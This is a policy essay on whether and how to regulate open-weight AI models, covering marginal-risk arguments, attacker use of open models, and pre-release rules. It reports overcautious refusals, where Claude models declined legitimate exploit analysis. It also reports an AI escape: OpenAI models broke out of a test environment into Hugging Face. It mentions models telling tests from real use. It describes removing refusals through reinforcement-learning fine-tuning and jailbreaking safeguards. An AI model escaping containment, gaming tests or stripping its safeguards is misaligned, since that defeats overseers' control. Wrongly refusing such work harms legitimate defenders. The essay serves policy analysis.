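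This is a good answer about any one release, but it never gives a developer a reason to stop releasing models. A developer who expects competitors to publish similar models can always conclude that its own release changes nothing. NTIA rejected that conclusion, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it omits the benefits of openness and risks that nobody has thought of.

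The usual remedy is to add a limit on absolute risk. The appendix to NTIA's report gives an example, a grid for the risk that AI helps someone make a weapon. One axis is how much training the person would need, from a specialised doctorate down to none, and the other is how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon from materials sold without legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. The grid stays the same when another developer publishes a model. NTIA offered it only as an illustration.

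Once a model above an absolute limit is public, the limit would also block later models that add almost no risk. If the regulator allows those models, small increases in risk can again add up above the limit. The regulator could avoid this by comparing every release with the models available on a fixed date. In the example, a limit of 100 added attacks since that date would be reached after five releases.

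### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI used both kinds of test in August 2025, when deciding whether to release gpt-oss. Its researchers tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one this good from scratch.

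The researchers first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. For biology, they trained it to search the web while answering specialist questions, and to find errors that o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find hidden text.

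They then compared the result with closed and open-weight models. The closed model was o3, and for biology they used a version of it that does not refuse requests. This version stood in for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the ordinary one, so the comparison assumed that the closed model's safeguards fail. The open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
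|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on making biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About level | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |
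| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

The hacking training made little difference. The original model already accepted these tasks, and web searches helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

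OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss rested on both its absolute and its marginal risk. In absolute terms, the fine-tuned model was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. For biology, that threshold means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was also only slightly ahead of open-weight models that anyone could download. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and said that this contributed to the decision to publish. They also warned that a series of releases could reach high or critical levels without any single large jump.

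The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss. This made it look more dangerous compared with its three open competitors, which might also have improved with the same fine-tuning. But the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did.

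The study also found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss and had not cut o4-mini's data in this way. This is a reason for caution about filtering training data. But halving the data is a weak form of filtering, so the result does not rule out the stronger effect that other researchers have found when they removed data more thoroughly.

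### Why the same argument would be harder to make now

OpenAI's absolute argument worked because gpt-oss was behind a closed model that was below the danger threshold. Being behind is much less reassuring when the closed model may be dangerous. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. By June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrower hacking tasks. This does not show that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in biology, but a developer could not call GLM-5.2 safe merely because it trailed the leading closed models.

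Open-weight models can also do more than they could in 2025. In OpenAI's study, gpt-oss could not complete any simulated network attack without hints. A year later, GLM-5.2 got through about a third of the steps in AISI's main simulated network, and GLM-5.3 could build working browser exploits. Wallace and colleagues had expected that even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continued at the same pace.

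It has become easier to argue that a new open-weight model adds little risk beyond that of existing open models, which is itself a problem. A new model as good as GLM-5.3 at writing exploits would pass a comparison with existing open models because it adds very little to the risk GLM-5.3 already poses, even if a regulator would have rejected GLM-5.3 itself.

A developer repeating the study would also find it harder to choose a closed model as the baseline. OpenAI sold o3 to the public, so it was reasonable to assume that a skilled attacker could jailbreak it. If the baseline were a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview with its refusals removed, it would overstate the capabilities most attackers can already get and make an open release look less harmful than it is.

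### What attackers have done with open-weight models

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes how the group used ARTEX, a program that lets a language model plan a break-in and choose the commands, while a person picks the targets and steps in at important points. ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

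CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside the networks of nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company put the number of compromised targets at about 140, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

The model mainly made the attackers faster. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The techniques were familiar. The group used authentication keys from a 2022 file against a Greek government body, which had probably never replaced the keys. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the system probably lets one operator try more techniques on more targets at once than manual work would allow.

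Other groups have used ARTEX too. An FBI alert of 13 November, described in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), linked ARTEX to the theft from South Korean financial institutions of data on about 67,000 people, and to an attack on a backup service that exposed more than 2,250 of its customers. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on the attackers' systems that investigators had examined. The FBI attributed this to the models' balance of abilities, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when the user presents an attack as a security test.

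Attackers have not always chosen the open-weight model closest to the frontier. TeamT5's researchers told The Straits Times in August that they had seen no incidents involving Moonshot's more powerful Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run. They also said that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since starting to use AI, though other causes may have contributed to the increase. A rule that covered only open-weight models near the frontier could miss the cheaper ones that these groups prefer.

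### Whether openness made the difference

Attackers also use closed models. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese company selling hacking software consulted ChatGPT for help decrypting the Signal messages of an employee at a Western think tank it was attacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a lone attacker who relied on DeepSeek but also tried Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He did not fully compromise any of his targets. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

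Criminals can also steal access to hosted models. SiliconANGLE describes a campaign in May against a cloud provider's AI model service. The attacker gave a compromised account administrator privileges, then filled in the form required to unlock the models. Amazon observed a group that used stolen keys to pay for AI models and then used the models to look for more keys.

None of the FBI's reasons for DeepSeek's popularity requires public weights. A closed service could also be cheap and have weak guardrails, although publishing the weights probably helps keep prices down by letting many hosts compete. It is also unclear whether Vapor Panda ran its own copy of the model or paid for a hosted one. If it used a hosted copy, the host could have closed its account.

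Openness may have mattered more in a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky documented. Help Net Security says the language model ran on the attackers' own control server. If this is literally true, the attackers must have had the weights, and no provider could have monitored how they used the model.

The reports fit the view that closed models' safeguards push some attackers towards other models. Hackers told to choose freely would presumably want the strongest model, and TeamT5 says they do want Western ones. But nobody has shown how many of these attacks would have failed or never happened without DeepSeek. Counting known cases would not show this, because closed developers can detect misuse on their own services, while an attacker running a private copy leaves no records with the developer.

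In the ARTEX attacks, openness had its clearest effect through the program itself, whose code was public. Its developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating, and Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days after the withdrawal. DeepSeek would face the same difficulty if it tried to withdraw its published weights.

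## What is lost if open models are held behind the frontier

Lawful users choose open-weight models for some of the same reasons as the attackers who ran ARTEX. The models are cheap, they refuse less often, and nobody else needs to see how they are used. An August 2025 article in AI Frontiers argued that keeping such models behind the frontier would create a "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent capable AI from a few companies. It proposed that governments permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only when there is good evidence of a risk that cannot be reduced more cheaply.

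A rule that kept open-weight models far behind the frontier would deprive users of whatever newer open models would have added, though people could keep using the models they had already downloaded. If the rule held open models 12 months behind instead of 5, their users would always be seven months further behind, which would hardly matter for some purposes.

### Benefits that older models mostly provide

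Running a model privately lets a hospital protect patients' records and a government keep its citizens' data in the country, without relying on a closed developer's promises. Local models also respond without waiting for a data centre and keep working when the connection fails; Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone. Any open-weight model offers these advantages, but users give up more quality to get them the further open models trail closed ones. Many organisations could not run the newest models privately anyway. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), so smaller users would probably rent the model from a host and trust that host with their data.

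If open-weight models trailed closed ones by 12 months, outside researchers could be a year late in examining new dangers, because nobody can study a behaviour in a model too weak to show it. Closed developers could let auditors examine their weights privately, but unless the law required this, they would choose who got to look. Outside researchers could still use older open-weight models to study many general questions, such as how fine-tuning damages safety training. A company could also still inspect the particular model it uses for hidden flaws, however far that model trails.

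Older models also provide much of the saving in price. Lindy.ai, a San Francisco startup whose AI assistants handle email and meetings, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on the salaries of over two dozen employees. It switched to DeepSeek V4 and cut the cost of running its models by 90%, according to *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review that draws on an American radio interview. CAISI had estimated that the strongest version of V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, which was evidently close enough for Lindy's assistants.

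*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites two broader figures from a November report by committees of the US House of Representatives. American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per token, the unit of text providers charge for. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. The 30-fold price difference is a maximum and excludes the cost of running a model privately. The 60% share comes from one marketplace, whose customers may be unusually sensitive to price.

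The gap between open and closed models affects how much of a company's work the cheaper open model can do. In an invented example, a company spends $100,000 a month on a closed model, and an open-weight model could do 80% of the work at a tenth of the price. Using both would cut the bill to $28,000. If a wider gap meant that the open model could do only half the work, the bill would be $55,000. The company would still save money, but $27,000 a month less.

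The gap also determines how long frontier developers can charge for work that only frontier models can do before open models compete with them. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in the frontier. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* rejects this as a misunderstanding of how markets create value. If Ball is right, a narrow gap reduces investment in the frontier, though people who think the frontier is already advancing too fast might welcome that.

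### Benefits that need weights near the frontier

An open-weight model gives a business an alternative if its supplier raises prices or, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June, suddenly cuts customers off. If open models were a year behind, a company that sorts support requests could still switch to one with little trouble, but a company whose product works only with the latest models would have no real alternative.

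Some critics think that businesses are exchanging dependence on American companies for dependence on Chinese ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that widespread adoption of Chinese models gives the Chinese government leverage. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) add that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Under either step, a company would keep the weights it already has but lose access to later models, so lasting independence requires several suppliers of near-frontier weights, preferably in different countries.

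Defenders against cyberattacks may need strong open-weight models most. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Investigators first tried Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. Brookings reports that they then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind the best closed models on AISI's narrow hacking tasks. A model from a year earlier, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, would probably have been less useful, since gpt-oss could not complete a simulated network attack without hints.

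Open-weight models can also make routine security checks cheaper. The security company Semgrep tested how well GLM-5.2 finds a common flaw that lets one user of a website reach another user's records. Cyber Security News reports that it scored 39% on a measure that combines the share of real flaws a tool finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 32 to 37%. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 for each flaw it found, roughly a sixth of the cost of comparable work with Claude. The test was narrow, but it covers the kind of work a small company might otherwise skip.

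### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it had narrowed the gap with American models just as businesses were questioning what those models cost. The next day David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, called the news "concerning". He used it to argue for light regulation in the United States, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

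Other officials wanted to restrict Chinese models. On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived efforts that opponents of regulation had stopped in 2025. Officials had considered that year adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Two days later Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios still defended open development and what he called legitimate distillation.

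The open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" followed on 24 July. Microsoft organised it, and 235 companies had signed by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and the security company CrowdStrike (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They asked policymakers to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted targeted legal measures against unlawful copying of closed models, but not sweeping limits on distillation.

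Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In Anthropic's reply, published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition in at least some uses. He doubted that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He supported chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models instead of a ban.

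Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot published K3's weights the same day. The main exchange therefore took place before anyone could download the model.

Each side had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and many of the startups that signed build products on cheap models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. OpenAI had interests on both sides because it developed closed models but had also published the open-weight gpt-oss. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic, both planning to sell shares to the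 public, had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. The report is compatible with Amodei's denial, since chip controls and action against distillation would restrict those rivals without banning open weights.

After the outcry, the administration set aside the harshest options and turned to making American models more competitive. OpenAI's support for openness later became more qualified. In August, after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

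### Whether wide access favours defenders

In cybersecurity, defenders have some advantages when both sides use the same model. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it, as Epoch AI explains. A defender who finds the flaw can fix it without building an exploit, and a software maker can search its code before releasing it. But the fix has to reach every user, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Wide access therefore favours organisations such as Mozilla that can write and deliver fixes quickly. It does much less for the owners of devices that nobody can patch. It also wouldn't help volunteer maintainers who already had more reports than they could handle, unless the model also wrote reliable fixes.

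The open letter makes a good case that defenders need strong models, but they don't always need public weights. Restricted access, such as Anthropic and Z.ai gave selected security partners, gives defenders a head start that immediate publication does not. But it reaches only approved users, and an organisation under attack may not have time to apply. Near-frontier open weights are therefore most valuable to defenders when few of them have access to strong closed models or approval is slow. Nobody has measured whether open weights help defenders more than attackers in those conditions.

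The argument for wide access is weaker in biology. The open letter discusses defence only in terms of cybersecurity. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, long before defences were ready. A model might help design a vaccine, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, and public weights do little to speed that up. There are also far fewer vaccine developers and public health laboratories than software maintainers, so it is more practical to vet them for access to a closed model.

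Attackers also need laboratory skill and materials, and AI Frontiers points out that synthetic biology companies can control the supply of dangerous ingredients. It also cites the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which found that AI's real-world effect on such attacks was unclear. Amodei describes the imbalance as a worry and wants pre-release tests to settle the question.

If developers can filter dangerous biology out of the training data thoroughly enough, they may be able to give software defenders a strong tool without the biological risk.

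### Banning Chinese models at home

Amodei argues that a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models would do little to prevent misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is largely right about the attacks described earlier. A foreign espionage group would keep its copy of DeepSeek, while American companies that obeyed the ban would have to use the best open-weight model from elsewhere, which would be further behind closed models.

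How much those companies would lose depends on how far other open-weight models trail the Chinese ones, not on the gap between open and closed models. Uren judged in November that American open-weight models were worse than Chinese ones. Amazon has since released Ergo, which may narrow the difference. Li reports that in July, 179 founders and companies represented by the Little Tech Association, an American startup group, asked the White House to preserve access to foreign open-weight models. They warned that broad restrictions would raise their costs and favour established companies.

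Informal pressure could have similar effects. Ball described a strategy of creating just enough regulatory risk that banks and other regulated companies would avoid Chinese models. He thought frightening the large cloud providers as well would push startups towards "sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Users who moved to these providers could end up less secure than before.

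A ban could in theory slow attackers by reducing the income that pays for the next Chinese model, but the effect might be small because companies that download weights often pay the developer nothing. The American rule on remote access to chips is more direct, but it also affects lawful users. If it delays the next Chinese flagship models, as analysts told VOA it could, American companies that build on these models will have to wait too.

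Amodei's objection does not address the fear that lawful users will be the victims. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They expect models to be harder to trace, because a company can rename one and build it into another product. They also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Uren finds their account of the security risks vague and thinks such hidden problems could exist in any AI system. He is reassured that the delivery company DoorDash, which uses Chinese models, treats their outputs as untrusted and checks the files.

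The committees recommend prohibiting Chinese models in federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but not banning them generally, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Department of Homeland Security had already ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products in October. The administration has also discussed requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports. These measures would leave most businesses free to use the models, though public disclosure could deter some. Cursor, whose programming tool is built partly on a Moonshot model, has told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned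 Cursor*.

The committees also want a national programme to build better American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing and lawful access to frontier models for training. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes separate legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If these efforts succeeded, American companies would lose less by giving up Chinese models. But better American models could also narrow the gap between open and closed models, and attackers could download them too.

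## Who can be regulated once weights are public

Any rule on open-weight models needs somebody to obey it. Seger told Time in 2024 that open development has "no central, regulatable entity". She could have meant that nobody trains open models centrally, which is false for models near the frontier; that nobody controls the models after release, which is largely true; or that no single state has authority over every developer, which is true.

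### Who trains the strongest open models

Open-weight models aren't developed collectively the way open-source software often is, though the comparison partly explains the belief that open AI has no central developer. Many companies and volunteers write Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. Intel and AMD, for instance, each maintain the parts that support their own chips. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) explain the difference in *Open-Access AI*. When a programmer proposes a change to Linux, the maintainers can read it, judge its effects and merge it. Outsiders who have a model's weights but not its training data can't reliably predict what a change will do, and they can't rebuild the model on a different design, so nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.

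Each new generation of a leading open-weight model therefore comes from a company that can afford to train it, and the companies near the frontier are few and well known. Seger's description is a much better fit for the people who adapt these models. In the same interview, she talked about open communities, which include academics, independent developers and non-profit laboratories.

A developer loses control over copies of a model once it publishes the weights, but other companies still influence how people get those copies and where they run them.

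Every developer answers to some government, but its models may harm people who live under a different one. The US government can't order Moonshot or Z.ai to withhold a model, but the Chinese government can. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that both governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who expects that if models like Claude Mythos are considered risky, China won't want them open either.

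### How the gap affects the search for developers

A narrow gap makes it easier to predict who will publish a dangerous ability. Suppose that a closed model with a new ability costs C dollars to train, and that the cost of reaching the same ability falls tenfold each year. If open-weight developers match it after L months, the first open-weight model with that ability costs about:

cost = C × 10^(−L/12)

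If a model initially costs a hypothetical $500 million to build, building a comparable one after a 6-month lag would cost about $160 million. Only a few companies in the world would spend that much on one model, and a regulator could list them. After a 24-month lag, the cost would be $5 million, which many universities, start-ups and government agencies could afford.

This advantage is temporary, because a rule aimed at a handful of large developers covers each ability only while it is expensive to develop. A version costing $5 million becomes possible after two years, even if a large company published the ability much earlier.

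The same narrow gap makes losing control more serious, because defenders have had only a few months to prepare when the weights come out. Seger treated a narrow gap as the harder case for regulators, which is true after release. But it may be the easier case before release, which is a reason to concentrate on developers while they still have the only copy.

### The shutdown of June 2026

The United States government can restrict access to an AI model while its developer still holds the weights. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals, which led the company to cut off every user worldwide. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered Claude Mythos 5 and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

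The evidence behind the order is disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, cites public reports that another company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic answered that the government had shown it only a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few simple flaws, which other public models could find without one. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

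On 26 June the government let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

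Even this power over closed models may have a weak legal basis. The department treated remote use of a model as an export, but it had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that a customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department exceeded its authority.

Still, the order worked within hours. If the department had instead written to Amazon about Ergo a week after Amazon published the model's weights, Amazon could have stopped running it for customers and deleted its own upload. But everyone who had downloaded Ergo would still have had it, and the department would have had no list of who they were. Dawn reports that soon after the June order, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. A published model has no such customer list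 to approve.

Mistakes are also easier to correct while the developer holds the weights. If the June order was a mistake, it deprived Anthropic's customers of Fable 5 for 19 days. A government can lift a mistaken delay to an open release, but it can't reverse the release itself. This favours checking models before publication, though it doesn't justify delaying every model, because delays also keep models from lawful users.

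### What a rule can require before release

Before publication, the developer can test the model, retrain it or decide not to release it. No other party in the chain has all these options. Developers have mostly set their own standards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, while DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks of gpt-oss's release without presenting comparable tests. A longer report by Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

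The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai have since proposed a standard, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model after documenting it and taking basic precautions. It would release a yellow model in stages, restrict who can download the weights, or offer only an API while it decides whether to release them. It would suspend the release of a red model. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the developer can no longer contain it, and hosts and defenders have to respond.

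The developer chooses a zone by considering what hostile users could make the model do, who they are, where they might run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because monitoring and restricted access reduce a closed model's risk.

The framework's point about society's resilience is sensible but hard to apply. The same model could be acceptable in a country with strong cyberdefences and unacceptable in one without them, and people in both can download published weights. A careful developer would have to judge the release by the least prepared country likely to suffer from it. The framework also relies on overall judgment and gives no numerical limits, so two developers could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Z.ai helped write the framework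 and publishes the kind of model it covers, so a government has reason to want an outside check on how developers apply it.

### Testing the model that others could make

Ordinary safety tests examine the model as released. They reveal little about what an altered copy could do, so a rule for open-weight developers would have to require adversarial fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI used on gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues consider such testing necessary before an open release, and want auditors to have full access to the weights.

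They describe the result as a tighter upper bound on what attackers could get from the model. The bound holds only for attackers no better equipped than the testers. If the testers have small datasets and a few weeks, a team with better data and a year may get more. A legal requirement to "test for the worst case" would mean little unless it specified what kind of attacker to assume. A rule would need details like OpenAI's assumption of an expert team with at least a million dollars for computing.

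Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of possible attacker:

- ordinary users, who rely on tools that others have published
- skilled developers with a single powerful machine
- professional teams that can retrain the whole model
- organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own

Testing has to match the skill of the most capable group likely to share its work. Amateurs are the most numerous, but once a professional team has altered a model and published the copy, amateurs can download and run it.

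Passing such a test is also weaker evidence than failing it. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A regulator could reasonably block a model that fails, but if the model passes, the regulator still has to decide how much doubt to accept. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes reassuring results harder to trust. They recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the training data, design, available tools or form of release changes significantly.

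### Safeguards that survive a download

A developer whose model fails the test could try to make it safer before publishing. The safeguard would have to be part of the weights and survive further training by people who want to remove it.

Filtering the training data has the strongest evidence behind it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data stripped of text relevant to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, and filtering outperformed safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten without worsening performance on unrelated tasks.

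To misuse a filtered model, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge as well as remove any tendency to refuse. Supplying the knowledge doesn't require training, because O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information placed in its prompt or found with a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most against people who don't have the information and wouldn't know where to look.

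It is also unclear how well the method works on frontier models. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, around 145 times as many as the models in the study, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related science. Tse and colleagues note that researchers haven't established which training material produces which abilities.

Filtering training data is probably less suited to preventing hacking. A developer can remove papers on dangerous biological viruses and still sell a good programming assistant, but it can't easily remove what a model needs to understand software flaws, because programmers use the same knowledge to fix them.

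Modular training might preserve more of the useful knowledge. The developer would train the model so that a dangerous ability sits in a separate module, then publish the weights without that module. In principle, the developer could still offer the complete model to approved laboratories through its own service, without a second training run. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

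Their review covers several other safeguards too.

| Safeguard | How it works | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | A small amount of further training can undo it |
| Unlearning | Tries to erase knowledge from a finished model | It often hides the knowledge, and researchers have recovered it with little effort |
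| Tamper-resistant training | Makes other safeguards expensive to remove | Promising, but not yet robust |
| Guard models | Screen prompts and answers | Users can leave them out, though they still prevent some accidents |
| Encryption and hardware locks | Let the model run only with an authorised key | Nobody has demonstrated them at frontier scale |

Regulators should be careful about accepting a developer's claim that its safeguard lasts. Tse and colleagues cite research finding that the usual tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. For example, testing a safeguard against only one form of retraining doesn't show whether it would survive others.

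Staged release doesn't need a durable safeguard. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model through its API, and finally published the weights. Until that last step, Z.ai could have stopped if a partner had found something alarming. After it, the only benefit of the earlier stages was the time they had given people to prepare. A rule on staged release should therefore state what has to happen at each stage, such as partners reporting their results or software makers distributing urgent fixes. If the rule only set a waiting period, nobody might use the time.

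### Making developers answer for altered copies

A legislature can also give developers a reason to be careful by making them responsible for what others do with their models. California tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

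The duty also applied to "derivatives" of a covered model, which included exact copies and most altered ones. Someone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have become the developer of a new covered model, with duties of their own. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care.

Almost every altered copy an attacker might make would have fallen below the bill's $10 million threshold. Nobel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a dedicated bad actor could remove a model's safety guardrails for less than $200. In practice, the bill would have required open-weight developers to anticipate cheap alterations before publishing the weights.

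To hold a developer liable for a crime committed with a copy of its model, the state would have had to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care, and a developer that had tested thoroughly for misuse would have had a defence. The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down. No open-weight developer could have complied if this had covered every copy, but the final version limited it to copies under the developer's control.

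Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that developers can't predict every use of their models. The objection is strongest for unusual uses. It is weaker for the removal of safeguards, which developers can expect even if they can't know who will do it, because it has followed the release of most major open-weight models.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He did not base the veto on the part about responsibility for altered copies. Because the bill never became law, no court has tested that part, and it would have been difficult to enforce against Chinese companies.

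### Sites that distribute weights

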